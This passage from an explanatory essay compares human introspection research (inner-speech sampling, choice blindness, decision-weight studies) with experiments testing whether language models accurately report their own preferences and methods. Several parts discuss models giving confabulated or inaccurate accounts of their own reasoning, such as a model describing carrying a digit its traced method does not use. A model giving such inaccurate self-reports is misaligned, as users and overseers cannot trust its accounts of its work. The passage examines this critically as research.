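One moment can contain several kinds of experience, so the columns don't add up to 100%. The Berlin ranges come from only 12 to 22 moments per person, so the true ranges are probably narrower, but other DES research also points to large differences between people. The Psychologist reports that some people say they experience inner speech all the time and others say they never do.

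The students' estimates are far above the sampled rates. Hurlburt, Heavey and colleagues, in *Measuring the Frequency of Inner-Experience Characteristics*, conclude that questionnaires give frequencies two to four times as high as DES does, and that nobody can reconcile the two. Some of the difference may come from the scale, since a student who marks a point two-thirds of the way towards "always" may mean only "a lot". The table also compares different people, so it can't show that any one of them was wrong.

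### Jane, who thought she talked to herself nearly all the time

The Berlin study allows a comparison between each person's general estimate of their inner speech and their own sampled moments. Participants lay in a brain scanner for five minutes with nothing to do, then estimated how much of that time they had spent in inner language. After several days of DES training, they returned for nine longer scans with four beeps each, which gave 36 sampled moments per person.

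A participant whom the researchers call Jane believed she talked to herself nearly all the time, and estimated 95% for the first scan. Inner speech appeared in 5 of her 36 samples, or 14%. It appeared in only one of her 12 samples from everyday life. She was waiting for a train at the time, and was attending more to some children's chatter and to what she was writing. Another participant, Susan, estimated 20%, but 39% of her samples contained inner speech.

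Jane's estimate and her samples covered different scans, so she may have talked to herself more during the first one, but she had made the same claim about her life in general. Chance can't explain the difference either, since 5 out of 36 samples would be unlikely if the true rate were much above 30%. She may have used "inner speech" more loosely than her interviewers did, but counting every unsymbolised thought as talking to herself would have added at most 39 percentage points, for a total of 53%.

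When the participants repeated the five-minute scan and the questionnaire at the end, the largest mismatch for inner speech fell from 81 to 29.5 percentage points. Practice may have made them better at noticing their experience. They had also just described it in 13 interviews, and could have based their new estimates on what they remembered saying.

### Wrong about the moment or wrong about the habit

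Two kinds of error could explain why Jane's general claim didn't match her samples. She may have misjudged the sampled moments, for instance by not noticing that she was talking to herself when the beep came. Or she may have described each moment correctly but generalised wrongly about how often she talks to herself.

Suppose that a person is really using inner speech in a share $p$ of moments. They report it with probability $h$ when it is there, and with probability $f$ when it isn't. The share of samples in which they report it should then be about

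$$r = ph + (1-p)f$$

For Jane, $r$ was 0.14. If her claim of 95% was right, $h$ can have been at most about 0.15. She must then have missed at least about 85% of her inner speech, despite reporting within a second or two and having practised noticing it for days. It is more plausible that she generalised badly. Hurlburt and other critics of questionnaires argue that people asked to look back rely on recent or striking experiences and on what they already believe about their minds.

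Even someone who remembered every moment could generalise wrongly by ignoring the setting. Another of the Berlin participants, Jack, had mental images in 85% of his everyday samples but only 19% of those from the scanner, so "I mostly think in pictures" would have been true of him only outside the scanner. Among the five participants, those who had more of each of the other four kinds of experience in everyday life also tended to have more of it in the scanner, but this was not true of images.

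### Schwitzgebel's doubts about the moment itself

This comparison assumes that people's reports of a moment are more reliable than their generalisations. The philosopher Schwitzgebel thinks that reports of a moment are often unreliable too. In a 2002 article he asked readers to picture the front of their house and say how much of it was clear at once, whether the image held steady, and whether the parts they weren't thinking about had any colour. Many people hesitate over such questions, even though they are supposedly picturing the house as they answer.

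In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008), Schwitzgebel extended the argument to other kinds of experience. People commonly think they see a wide area clearly, but if they stare straight ahead and slowly bring a playing card in from the side, they are surprised to find they can't read it until it is nearly in front of them. He also writes that his wife can tell from his face that he is angry about doing the dishes, when he has sincerely looked for anger and found none. That example is weaker than the card, because a person's face might show anger that he doesn't feel.

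Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel had already debated this in their joint book, *Describing Inner Experience?* (2007), for which they interviewed a young woman they call Melanie about her sampled moments. Hurlburt agreed that people's generalisations about their experience are untrustworthy, as are most unaided attempts to look inward. But he thought Schwitzgebel's evidence came mainly from such unaided attempts, as when people picture a house on request and then answer abstract questions about the image's stability. Trained participants have a different task, which is to describe a single moment picked out by a random beep. Hurlburt also gave weight to the fact that some participants come to report the opposite of what they expected. Schwitzgebel worried that participants have to remember the moment until the interview and throughout it, and may fill in details or pick up on what the interviewers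 expect.

Jane's case supports Hurlburt, since her samples would have been full of talking if she had only been repeating her beliefs. It doesn't settle whether the interviewers influenced the reports, because Hurlburt led the interviews in Berlin and already thought that people overestimate their inner speech. But Susan's samples contained more inner speech than she had claimed, so the interviewers weren't simply leading everyone to report less.

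Other results make reports of single moments harder to trust, because asking people at a random beep is evidently not enough to make their reports agree. Hurlburt (2018) discusses two studies of what people experience while reading. Moore and Schwitzgebel's readers reported speaking the text in their heads about 59% of the time, while in a study by Brouwers and colleagues, who used DES, the figure was about 3%. Hurlburt lists possible reasons for the gap, including the participants' training, the investigators' influence, and uncertainty about which moment and which experience the question referred to. Similarly, in an early study covered in *Inner Speech*, students who filled in a short questionnaire at each random beep reported an "interior monologue" about three-quarters of the time, compared with 20–25% in DES.

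Nobody can say which of these figures is closest to the truth, because there is no independent measure of inner speech. The DES percentages are therefore best read as trained people's reports under one careful procedure. They don't have to be exact to support the case for errors of generalisation, because Jane's claim and her samples are too far apart for both to be right.

### People who report little inner speech

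Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) asked whether people's general claims about their inner speech predict how well they perform on any task. They recruited 47 people with high scores for inner speech and 46 with low scores from a pool of 1,037 who had filled in a questionnaire. A typical item was about thinking through problems as a conversation with oneself.

In a memory task, participants saw five written words one after another and typed them in order. When the words were dissimilar, the high group got 4.19 right on average and the low group 3.69. In a rhyming task, participants saw two pictures and judged whether their names rhymed. When the rhyming names had similar spellings, such as "sock" and "clock", the high group was right 92.0% of the time and the low group 84.5%. When the spellings differed, as in "drawer" and "door", the figures were 83.8% and 77.8%. The low group was not reliably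 slower.

The groups did equally well at switching between adding and subtracting and at telling apart silhouettes of cats and dogs, although earlier research had linked both tasks to language. Some people may have found substitutes for inner speech. Nedergaard told the University of Copenhagen (2024) that some participants tapped their index finger for one kind of task and their middle finger for the other.

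In the memory and rhyming tasks, the disadvantage disappeared among people who said they had talked out loud. This fits the idea that the low scorers lacked the habit of silent speech and could make up for it by talking out loud. But only 13 low scorers talked out loud in the memory task, and they chose to do so themselves. Nedergaard and Lupyan, who did not preregister the experiments, urge caution about this result. It is also possible that people talk to themselves less because they find it hard to hold words in mind.

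Nedergaard and Lupyan proposed the word "anendophasia" for having no inner speech. Lind (2025), in *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice*, accepts the differences in performance but sees no compelling evidence that anyone has the condition. Nedergaard and Lupyan's choice of participants supports this objection, because they invited people into the low group with scores of up to 3.5 on a five-point scale, which is above the midpoint. A further commentary, *Fidelity Versus Validity Using Anendophasia as an Example*, treats anendophasia as a matter of what a person experiences, rather than a hidden trait that psychologists infer from test scores. On that view, only careful descriptions of a person's experience, not poor rhyming, could show that they have no inner speech.

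General claims can be poor estimates of frequency and still carry some information. If almost everyone overestimates their inner speech by a similar amount, those who claim the most may still have the most. But the Berlin results are a reason for caution, even with only five participants. Jane gave the highest estimate of her inner speech and had the lowest rate in the scanner.

### Comparing notes in an imagined song

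We might expect people who report no auditory imagery to have similar trouble with sounds. In *No clear evidence of a difference between individuals who self-report an absence*, Pounder, Eardley and colleagues (2024) tested 29 people with aphantasia and 30 with typical imagery. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how vividly they could imagine 14 sounds, such as a children's choir. The median rating was 1.1 in the aphantasic group and 5.5 in the other.

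For the main task, participants read a line from a well-known song, such as "I wanna dance with somebody", with two syllables underlined. They had to run through the song silently and say whether the second syllable was higher or lower than the first. An experimenter stayed in the room to make sure that nobody hummed. In a control task, participants compared pairs of real tones. The researchers scored both tasks as

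$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $H$ is how often a person answers "higher" when that is correct, $F$ is how often they answer "higher" when it is wrong, and $z$ converts each proportion into a distance along a bell curve. Guessing gives a score of 0. The average was 3.22 for real tones and 1.53 for imagined songs, so the imagery task was much harder, but it was not reliably harder for the aphantasic group. Nor was there a clear difference when the researchers kept only the 21 aphantasic people who reported almost no auditory imagery.

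The evidence that the groups are equal is weak. The Bayes factor in favour of no special difficulty with imagined pitch was 1.73. After Pounder's team excluded people who didn't know the songs, the groups had 26 and 28 participants, enough to reliably detect only a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations. Nedergaard and Lupyan could detect a difference of about 0.6, which Pounder's team could easily have missed.

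In a second task, participants learned two voices and then heard syllables that changed from one voice into the other in small steps. People who remember the voices vividly should switch abruptly from one answer to the other. The groups didn't differ reliably on this task either, but performance was unrelated to reported imagery, so the task may not measure imagery. The song task is more likely to measure it, because people with typical imagery who gave higher vividness ratings did slightly better.

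Pounder and colleagues suggest that aphantasic people may have treated pitch as height in space, perhaps with small finger movements that the experimenter didn't notice. If so, the participants' reports could be true, as with the visual tasks. These results also don't contradict the findings on inner speech, because the abilities may be separate. Someone might form words silently, as if about to say them, without hearing anything in their head.

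### Questions about an event and questions about a habit

"Do you think in words?" is a question about a pattern, so a tester can check the answer only by sampling many events from the settings the claim covers. A person may answer it badly but do well on a question about a single event, such as "Did you say the two names to yourself just now?", or the reverse. Testers likewise have to compare a model's general claims about its own abilities with many attempts at the relevant tasks.

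Asking about a specific event doesn't guarantee that the answer comes from that event. The students who reported an interior monologue at three-quarters of their beeps may partly have been describing how they believed they always think. Claude's claim to have carried the 1 has the same weakness, even though the user had asked about one particular sum.

One way to test whether people are reporting what just happened is to ask them the same question about inner speech under two conditions. They could judge some rhymes in silence and others while repeating "the" aloud to block inner speech. If they report just as much inner speech in both conditions, they are probably describing what they think they usually do.

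## Reasons and weights behind a choice, tested in people and in models

People explain their choices far more often than they describe their mental images or inner speech. Someone who says "I took this flat because it was quiet" is claiming that the quiet caused the choice. Experimenters can test such claims by changing the supposed cause and seeing whether people choose differently. Psychologists ran tests like this on people long before anyone ran them on language models. The accuracy of people's explanations has depended on whether they were thinking about the cause when they chose.

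### Stockings and detergents

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little access to the causes of their own judgements. Some of their evidence came from studies presented as consumer surveys in shops. They asked 378 passers-by to compare four nightgowns and another 52 to compare four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People picked the item they thought was the best quality, then explained their choice. They tended to choose items on the right, and they chose the right-most stockings almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied it when the interviewers asked whether it might have mattered.

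In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which contained hints. For example, "ocean–moon" was meant to make them more likely to answer "Tide" when they later had to name a detergent. The hints raised the average frequency of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned one as a reason for their answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

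When the experimenters asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably affected them. To check these answers, Nisbett and Wilson divided the number of students who reported an influence by an estimate of how many the pair had really influenced. If 20 out of 100 students who had seen a pair gave the expected answer, and 10 out of 100 who hadn't seen it did so, the pair influenced about 10 students. If 5 students reported an influence, the ratio would be 50%. The actual ratios ran from 0% to 244%, so for some words nobody reported the influence, and for others far more students reported one than the estimated number influenced.

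An experiment from 1931 suggests that even a correct explanation may be a guess. Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach both at the same time. When they got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging, and they usually soon thought of tying a weight to a cord to make a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. Maier had first shown some people a useless hint by twirling a weight on a cord. All of them said that this had helped and the swinging cord had not.

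### Where the outside-observer control came from

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their behaviour by drawing on general theories about what causes behaviour. For example, people may say they named a detergent because its brand is well known, since that is a plausible reason, and they are right whenever the theory happens to be right. Other people know the same theories, so they should be able to give the same explanations without access to the person's mind.

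Latané and Darley found that people were less likely to help someone in distress if others were present, but their participants insisted that the others had made no difference. When Latané and Darley described the experiments to people who had not taken part, these people also predicted that the presence of others would have no effect. Nisbett and Wilson later argued that because outsiders could guess the causes about as well as the participants, there was reason to doubt that the participants had looked inward at all.

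This is the origin of the outside-observer control, in which another person, a model or a classifier answers the same questions about the subject. If the subject does better than the observer, the subject must have used something that the observer lacked or failed to use. A tie is harder to interpret, because the subject may have introspected while the observer reached the same answers another way.

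### What the 1977 experiments leave open

Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results can't show how often people are wrong about their choices in general. This objection is weaker than it seems, because their own predictions were often wrong. Most of the things they expected to influence people had no effect, and many that they expected to have no effect did have one. The experimenters were therefore another group of outsiders who were about as accurate as the participants.

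The experiments also show that the hints influenced the group, but not which students they influenced. The hints raised the share of expected answers from 10% to 20%, so about half the students who gave those answers would have given them anyway. A student in that half who explained the answer by saying "my mother uses Tide" may have been right.

There is also a philosophical objection, made in *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), that the stockings experiment tests whether people know what caused their decision process, whereas introspection is about the process itself. A shopper might know that she felt all four pairs and that the last seemed softest, but not why it seemed softest. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), on how people rate AI systems' answers, makes a similar distinction. Someone who says "I chose this response because it was helpful" may be accurately describing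 how it struck them, even if they can't identify what made it seem helpful.

This objection is a better defense of the reasons shoppers volunteered than of their denials that position played a part. Those denials were claims about a cause, and for the group as a whole they were false.

### Explaining a choice one did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues found a way to ensure that some of people's explanations for their choices were wrong. In a 2005 experiment, which Johansson (2006) summarises in *Choice Blindness*, they showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces. Participants pointed to the face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph and asked why they had preferred it, but on three of the 15 trials used a card trick to hand over the other one.

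The researchers counted a swap as detected if the participant showed any sign of noticing it or voiced any suspicion in the interview afterwards. Even by this generous standard, participants detected no more than 26% of the swaps. They noticed more when they could look at the faces for as long as they liked than when they had two or five seconds. The similarity of the faces made no significant difference.

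Participants who missed a swap explained a choice they had not made. Some mentioned a detail that only the rejected face had, such as earrings, so it can't have been the reason for their original choice. The researchers compared these explanations with those for real choices and found no substantial difference in how emotional, specific or certain they were. Johansson et al. (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, also compared how often particular words occurred and found very few differences.

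Johansson takes this as a reason to doubt explanations of real choices too, and suggests that confabulation may be the norm. But someone who likes brown eyes might truthfully say "I liked her eyes" about the face they chose, and give the same answer, now invented, about the other face after a swap. The results show that a listener can't reliably tell true explanations from invented ones by their wording, so a tester needs other evidence of where an explanation came from.

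People may also miss a swap because their memory or attention fails. They may know why they prefer a face while choosing it, then forget seconds later when handed another. In an earlier, computer-based version of the experiment, participants who later saw all the pairs again tended to remember the swapped-in picture as the one they had preferred. When they explained their choice, some participants may have been sincerely describing what they liked about the face in front of them.

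### How researchers recover the weights behind a choice

The position of a stocking is an odd basis for a choice, and few people would think to mention it. Most choices between homes or films depend on attributes that people openly consider, such as size or price. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tested whether people know how much weight they give each attribute.

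Their five main experiments had 1,144 participants, of whom 723 made choices and 421 acted as observers. Each chooser made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films. A table described both options on nine attributes, which for homes included size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Choosers had to wait seven seconds before answering, so that they would read the table. The researchers told them to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it. Afterwards, choosers rated how much they had cared about each attribute. The homes were hypothetical, but the films were real, and choosers had to watch the trailer for one they had picked.

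A smaller example with three attributes shows how the researchers could check these ratings. Suppose Ann is choosing between homes that differ in size ($s$), kitchen quality ($k$) and quiet ($q$), each scored from 0 to 1. In the standard model, she adds up the scores after multiplying each by its weight:

$$V = w_s s + w_k k + w_q q$$

In Ann's first choice, home A is ahead by 0.5 on size and behind by 0.7 on the kitchen, and the homes are equally quiet. She picks A, so $0.5w_s$ must be greater than $0.7w_k$, which means that the kitchen's weight is less than about 0.71 of the weight of size. In her next choice, one home is ahead by 0.2 on size and the other by 0.6 on the kitchen. She picks the one with the better kitchen, so the kitchen's weight is more than 0.33 of the weight of size. More choices would narrow the range further. Because people aren't perfectly consistent, researchers usually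 assume that the better option is only more likely to win, for instance with the formula

$$P(\text{A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(V_A - V_B)}}$$

A computer then finds the weights that best explain all the choices together.

Suppose Ann's fitted weights are 1.0 for size, 0.5 for the kitchen and 0 for quiet, and she reports 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1. Both sets average 0.5. The fitted weights differ from that average by 0.5, 0 and −0.5, and the reported ones by 0.3, 0.1 and −0.4. The correlation is

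$$r = \frac{(0.5)(0.3) + (0)(0.1) + (-0.5)(-0.4)}{\sqrt{0.50 \times 0.26}} \approx 0.97$$

where 0.50 and 0.26 are the sums of the squared differences. A correlation of 1 would mean that her reports rose and fell exactly in step with the fitted weights.

If Ann had swapped her first two answers and reported 0.6 for size and 0.8 for the kitchen, the correlation would still have been 0.69. She would have been wrong about what mattered most to her, but would have got credit for knowing that she ignored quiet. So a high correlation can come partly from knowing what one didn't care about.

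### How accurate people were

The table shows how well reported weights matched fitted ones in the experiments by Morris and colleagues. It also shows how many people correctly described their whole method of choosing, which was a separate question.

| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, new pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosers analysed | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
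| Without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Each person's top three attributes only | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Whole method described correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

Around half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, so they could get a perfect score by naming it. The correlations fell only slightly when the researchers left these people out. They fell further, especially for films, when the researchers looked only at the attributes that mattered most to each person. Even so, people clearly knew more than which attributes they had ignored.

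These results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the experiment with homes to 147 people working in or trained in decision science, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three expected a correlation as high as 0.80, and none expected a higher one.

People were less accurate about their method. Many simplify a choice by using only one attribute, by giving equal weight to everything they care about, or by counting the attributes on which each option is better, ignoring by how much. The standard model, which uses none of these shortcuts, fitted only 40% of choosers. Between 35% and 47% of people got everything about their method right, whereas picking at random from the six possible methods would be right about 17% of the time. Ann, for example, might know that size mattered more to her than the kitchen, but not whether a slightly larger home counted for as much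 as a far larger one.

Older research on weights mostly assumed that everyone used the standard method. Morris and colleagues argue that this made people look less self-aware than they were, because researchers compared accurate reports with badly fitted weights. But the design Morris and colleagues used may have made accuracy easier. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, criticise older experiments for demanding more than 100 choices, since tired people may fall back on one simple rule. Morris's choosers made 100, plus ten for practice, so some may have done the same, and a single rule is easy to report. Choosers who weighed several attributes were still accurate, so simple rules can't fully explain the accuracy.

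Individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. Some of that spread must be noise, because a correlation based on nine attributes is a rough measure of one person's accuracy. The researchers also tried to predict who would be accurate, using questionnaires, a test of attention and a test of reasoning. None of these helped, including a questionnaire about how much insight people thought they had into themselves.

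### Could someone else have worked it out?

We could infer something about Ann's weights from her two choices, without any report from her. She could have done the same by remembering what she chose and working out what she must have cared about. To test how accurate such inferences are, Morris and colleagues paired each observer with an earlier chooser. Observers saw all of that person's choices and answered the same questions about them. They earned more money for more accurate answers, whereas the choosers had earned nothing extra for accuracy.

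The observers' average correlation was about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, compared with 0.80 and 0.57 for the choosers. Choosers were also 24–35% more likely than observers to describe the whole method correctly. Observers can therefore be fairly accurate, at least for homes, by watching the choices and knowing what people generally like, but choosers evidently had information that observers lacked.

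Choosers may have relied on memories of real house-hunting, or on personal beliefs such as "I can't stand a small home", rather than on introspection. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the whole difference in accuracy between choosers and observers, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate. Observers who were demographically similar to their chooser also did no better than others, although people with similar backgrounds may still hold different beliefs about themselves. The researchers propose a better test of whether the reports are grounded, which is to shift people's weights with a subtle visual cue whose effect they couldn't predict and see whether their reports shift too.

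The choosers also had an advantage only over human observers. The computer program that fitted the weights used only the choices, and the researchers treated its estimates as the truth. Under a definition like Song and colleagues', whether the choosers had privileged access therefore depends on how much calculation the outsider may do.

These results are compatible with those from 1977. Morris's choosers could see every attribute in a table, and nobody asked them whether an option's position on the screen had influenced them. People can know how much a kitchen matters to them without knowing that they prefer whichever option is on the right.

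### Models take the same test

Cash and Oppenheimer designed a shorter test of the same kind, called Knowledge of Weights. Participants make 14 choices, each between three homes that differ on six attributes. They then report their weights by rating each attribute's importance from 1 to 9 and by dividing 100% among the attributes. The statistical method can also detect preferences that the standard formula misses, such as wanting a home that is neither too small nor too large.

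In *Worth the Weight*, researchers gave this kind of test to 436 people and several language models. GPT-4o's reported weights matched its choices significantly less well than people's matched theirs. The more advanced GPT-5, Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were at least as accurate as people. *Worth the Weight* presents these results as evidence that models can have accurate knowledge of their own decision-making, and that this ability is relatively new.

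The scores alone can't show where this knowledge comes from. If a model's earlier choices are still in the conversation when it reports its weights, it can reread them and infer the weights, as Morris's observers did. A more capable model would be better at this, so the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 might reflect better inference from visible text.

A model could also report accurately without looking at its choices. It has learned from human writing what home buyers usually want, and this may guide both its choices and its reports. A model that tends to pick the larger home because people like space will also report that size matters, so its report can be accurate without being grounded. People can take the same shortcuts, but Morris's observers give an idea of how well a person can do with them. An equivalent test for a model would give another model the same record of choices. Researchers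 have used this type of control on other kinds of model self-knowledge.

### Giving a model preferences that nobody could guess

Morris also worked on an experiment that blocks both shortcuts. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which means they trained the finished models further, on choices made by 100 characters. Each character chose between products of one kind, such as condos for Macbeth. For each character, the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want a low ceiling as a high one. They trained the models on 50 choices per character but never showed them the weights.

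The researchers then gave the models new choices and used the answers to estimate the weights the models had learned. In separate conversations, they asked the models to imagine making a choice as one of the characters and report only how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The models couldn't see any of their own choices in these conversations, so they couldn't base their reports on rereading them. The researchers averaged the answers to ten such questions for each character.

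To check whether a model could guess the weights without the extra training, the researchers asked the original models the same questions. They later trained the preference-trained models to report the weights, using the correct weights for half the characters as examples, and tested them on the other half. The table gives the correlations.

| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Intended weights and those the model learned | 0.84 | 0.87 |
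| Learned weights and the original model's reports | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Learned weights and the trained model's reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training to report | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original models' reports were close to useless, so the trained models can't have relied only on what people usually like. The trained models' reports partly reflected the preferences they had acquired, but much less than their choices did. Practice in reporting closed a good part of that gap for characters whose weights had never appeared in the practice examples.

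The practice also helped with 100 new characters for whom the models had no trained preferences. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. Plunkett and colleagues take this as a sign that the training improved the models' general ability to explain their decisions. This result is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because the weights were no longer random. The models presumably chose according to common sense, and the training may have taught them to express common sense in numbers more accurately.

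### What a trained model may be reading from

The controls show that the information came from the fine-tuning, but not how it reached the model's reports. The researchers describe two possibilities in their online summary of *Self-Interpretability*. The model might detect the weights in its decision process as that process runs, which they think best deserves the name "introspection". Or the fine-tuning might have given the model a tendency to choose in a certain way and, separately, a stored description of that tendency. They call this second possibility "cached self-knowledge".

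People can have cached self-knowledge too. Someone whose family has always called him fussy about noise can say so without thinking about any particular flat, and he might go on saying it for years after he stopped minding noise. Similarly, a model with a separate stored description of itself would give the same report even if someone changed only the part that makes its choices. Its report would be accurate before the change, but not grounded in the process that makes the choices. Singh and colleagues say this experiment has strong controls against guessing from the input, but note that stored self-knowledge could explain the results.

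Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for evidence on this inside the network. They repeated the preference training with Qwen3, a family of models whose internal workings outsiders can examine, and tracked how choices and reports developed. Early in training, the largest model's fitted weights already correlated with the intended ones at 0.82, but its reports correlated with the fitted ones at only 0.25. Later in training, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, though nobody had trained the model to report.

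A model that learns to choose well evidently can't report its new preferences accurately straight away. The smaller models didn't learn to do so at all, though by the end they chose about as well as the largest. Two of them tended to report the reverse of what their choices showed, which the researchers can't explain.

Atkinson's team then asked whether choices and reports depend on the same parts of the network. They added small trainable components, called adapters, to the early version of the large model, which reported badly, and to the later one, which reported well. They trained the adapters on the preferences of one new character at a time, for 32 characters in all, and estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting. They then measured the similarity of the two patterns on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

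The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. In both groups, reporting depended most on layer 38 of the network's 64. Choosing also depended most on layer 38 in the accurate group, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate group. The researchers suggest that a model can report a preference only if it stores the preference early enough for its existing machinery for putting things into words to use it. As further support, they found that a 14-billion-parameter model that reported poorly after ordinary training gave markedly more accurate reports when they trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers.

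To check the estimates, Atkinson and colleagues switched on only the parts of an adapter that seemed most important for one task, then tested the model on the other. Models that reported accurately needed 8–12 times fewer parts than inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the adapter's effect. This is good evidence that the accurate models' choices and reports shared a source, and it makes it less likely that the reports came from an entirely separate stored description.

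All the accurate adapters were built on the later version of the model and all the inaccurate ones on the early version, so other differences between the versions may explain some of the gap between the groups. The groups' scores also overlap, so the measure can't show whether any one model's reports are grounded. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", which gets the answer right by a process unconnected with its choices. Some of the students who said they named Tide because of their mothers' habits may have been correct confabulators too.

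A model's choice and its report can also draw on the same source without the model observing its own decision. A model might store the fact that Prometheus dislikes noisy hotels and use it both to choose a hotel and to answer questions about him. Changing the stored fact would change both the choice and the report, so the report would be grounded in the preference. But the model would not have observed itself choosing, and might give the same report if it had never made a choice.

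### Comparing people's scores with models' scores

Plunkett and colleagues compare their trained models' correlations of about 0.75 with a figure of about 0.80 for people, which they describe as the highest on record, although Morris's second experiment with homes reached 0.86. The researchers also calculated the figures differently. For people, they averaged each person's correlation, and people who used a single attribute raised the average. For models, they compared the weights across all 100 characters together. Unlike the people, the models had also been trained to report using the correct answers.

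The bigger difficulty is that the experiments rule out different explanations. Morris's choosers had just made 100 choices and could remember some of them, so the evidence that they used more than memory is that they did better than observers. Plunkett's models had no past choices to consult and no ordinary preferences to draw on, so neither can explain even a correlation of 0.5. A model that scores 0.8 with its choices in view may still know less about itself than one that scores 0.5 without them.

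A fairer comparison would change the weights behind people's and models' choices in ways they could not predict, then ask them to report those weights before they had seen their own new choices. For people, researchers could use something like the subtle visual cues that Morris and colleagues suggest. For a model, they could alter the stored preference directly, since retraining might also teach the model a new description of that preference. If the reports matched the new weights, neither general knowledge nor an old description could explain the match.

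## How models solve imagery puzzles and sums, and what they say about it

Users ask models how they solved problems as well as why they preferred one thing to another. Checking a model's explanation of its method requires independent knowledge of that method, which a correct solution rarely provides. Some models do well on puzzles that seem to need mental pictures, but researchers know little about how the models solve them. Researchers have traced part of the method one model uses to add two-digit numbers, and it differs from the model's own description.

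### An umbrella made of letters

In 1989 the psychologists Finke, Pinker and Farah published a set of puzzles that people were supposed to solve by picturing shapes in their minds. One asks people to imagine a capital D, turn it 90 degrees to the left and attach a capital J to the bottom. The result looks like an umbrella. The instructions don't mention an umbrella, so psychologists took success at these puzzles as evidence that people inspect a mental picture.

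Someone who knows the relevant facts about letters and umbrellas can also reach the umbrella in words, without picturing anything. A capital D has a straight line on its left and a curve on its right. A quarter turn to the left moves the curve to the top and the line to the bottom, which makes a dome with a flat base. A J is an upright stem with a hook at its lower end, and a dome on a hooked stem fits the description of an umbrella.

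McCarty and Morales (2025), in *Artificial Phantasia*, gave language models 60 puzzles of this kind, 12 of them adapted from the 1989 experiment and 48 new. In one new puzzle, three touching "o"s sit above a "v", which could be balloons, a bouquet or an ice cream. The puzzles often had more than one reasonable answer, so 376 people rated how well each answer described a drawing of the finished shape, from 1 for "not at all" to 5 for "completely". These raters gave high marks to some very literal answers, such as "bd", so McCarty and Morales averaged the ratings with their own, which means half of each score depends on the experimenters' judgement.

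For comparison, 100 adults each solved 15 of the puzzles. They listened to recorded instructions so that seeing printed letters couldn't influence them, and they weren't allowed to draw.

| Who solved the puzzles | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.65 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 3.35 |
| o3-Pro | 3.31 |
| o3 | 3.13 |
| People | 2.85 |
| o3, generating an image at each step | 2.77 |
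| o4-mini | 2.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.65 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.12 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning effort | 2.04 |
| Qwen 3 VL | 1.99 |
| Qwen 3 | 1.58 |

Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and o3-Pro clearly did better than people on the imagery puzzles. McCarty and Morales say the same of o3, but its p-value of 0.0067 is above the threshold of 0.0028 that they set to allow for 18 comparisons. Memory of published puzzles can't explain much of the models' advantage, because most of the puzzles were new and no model solved all of the old ones.

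The comparison favours the models in one way, because they could write out long reasoning before answering, while people had to answer without drawing. GPT-5's score fell from 3.35 to 2.97, 2.53 and 2.04 as the researchers lowered the setting for how much it reasons. It therefore seems to solve much of the problem in its written reasoning, perhaps in steps like the verbal solution to the umbrella puzzle. People were better at recognising failure, giving some form of "I don't know" 54 times in 1,500 answers, while the models never did.

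McCarty and Morales conclude that the best models probably solved the puzzles by manipulating language, which would mean the task doesn't require pictures. Generating images lowered o3's score, but image generators often combine shapes wrongly, and the bad drawings may have misled it. The human results also suggest that pictures aren't essential. People's scores on the VVIQ, a questionnaire about how vivid their mental images are, didn't predict how well they did, and the only participant with the minimum score of 16 came fifth out of 100.

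These results don't show that a model could learn to solve the puzzles from language alone. All the models that outscored people accept images as well as text, so they had probably learned about shapes from pictures. Qwen 3, which handles only text, scored lowest. The related model Qwen 3 VL, which also takes images, did not score reliably higher, and both may have been too weak for the task. McCarty and Morales allow that models may reason in a language-like format enriched by training on images. They also suggest that models might represent spatial layout without pictures, as Phillips proposes for people with aphantasia.

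### What "I pictured it" would have to mean

McCarty and Morales did not ask the models how they had solved the puzzles. A model might have answered, "I pictured a dome with a hook under it." If that means the model had a visual experience, there is no accepted way to check it, and a high score on the puzzles wouldn't help.

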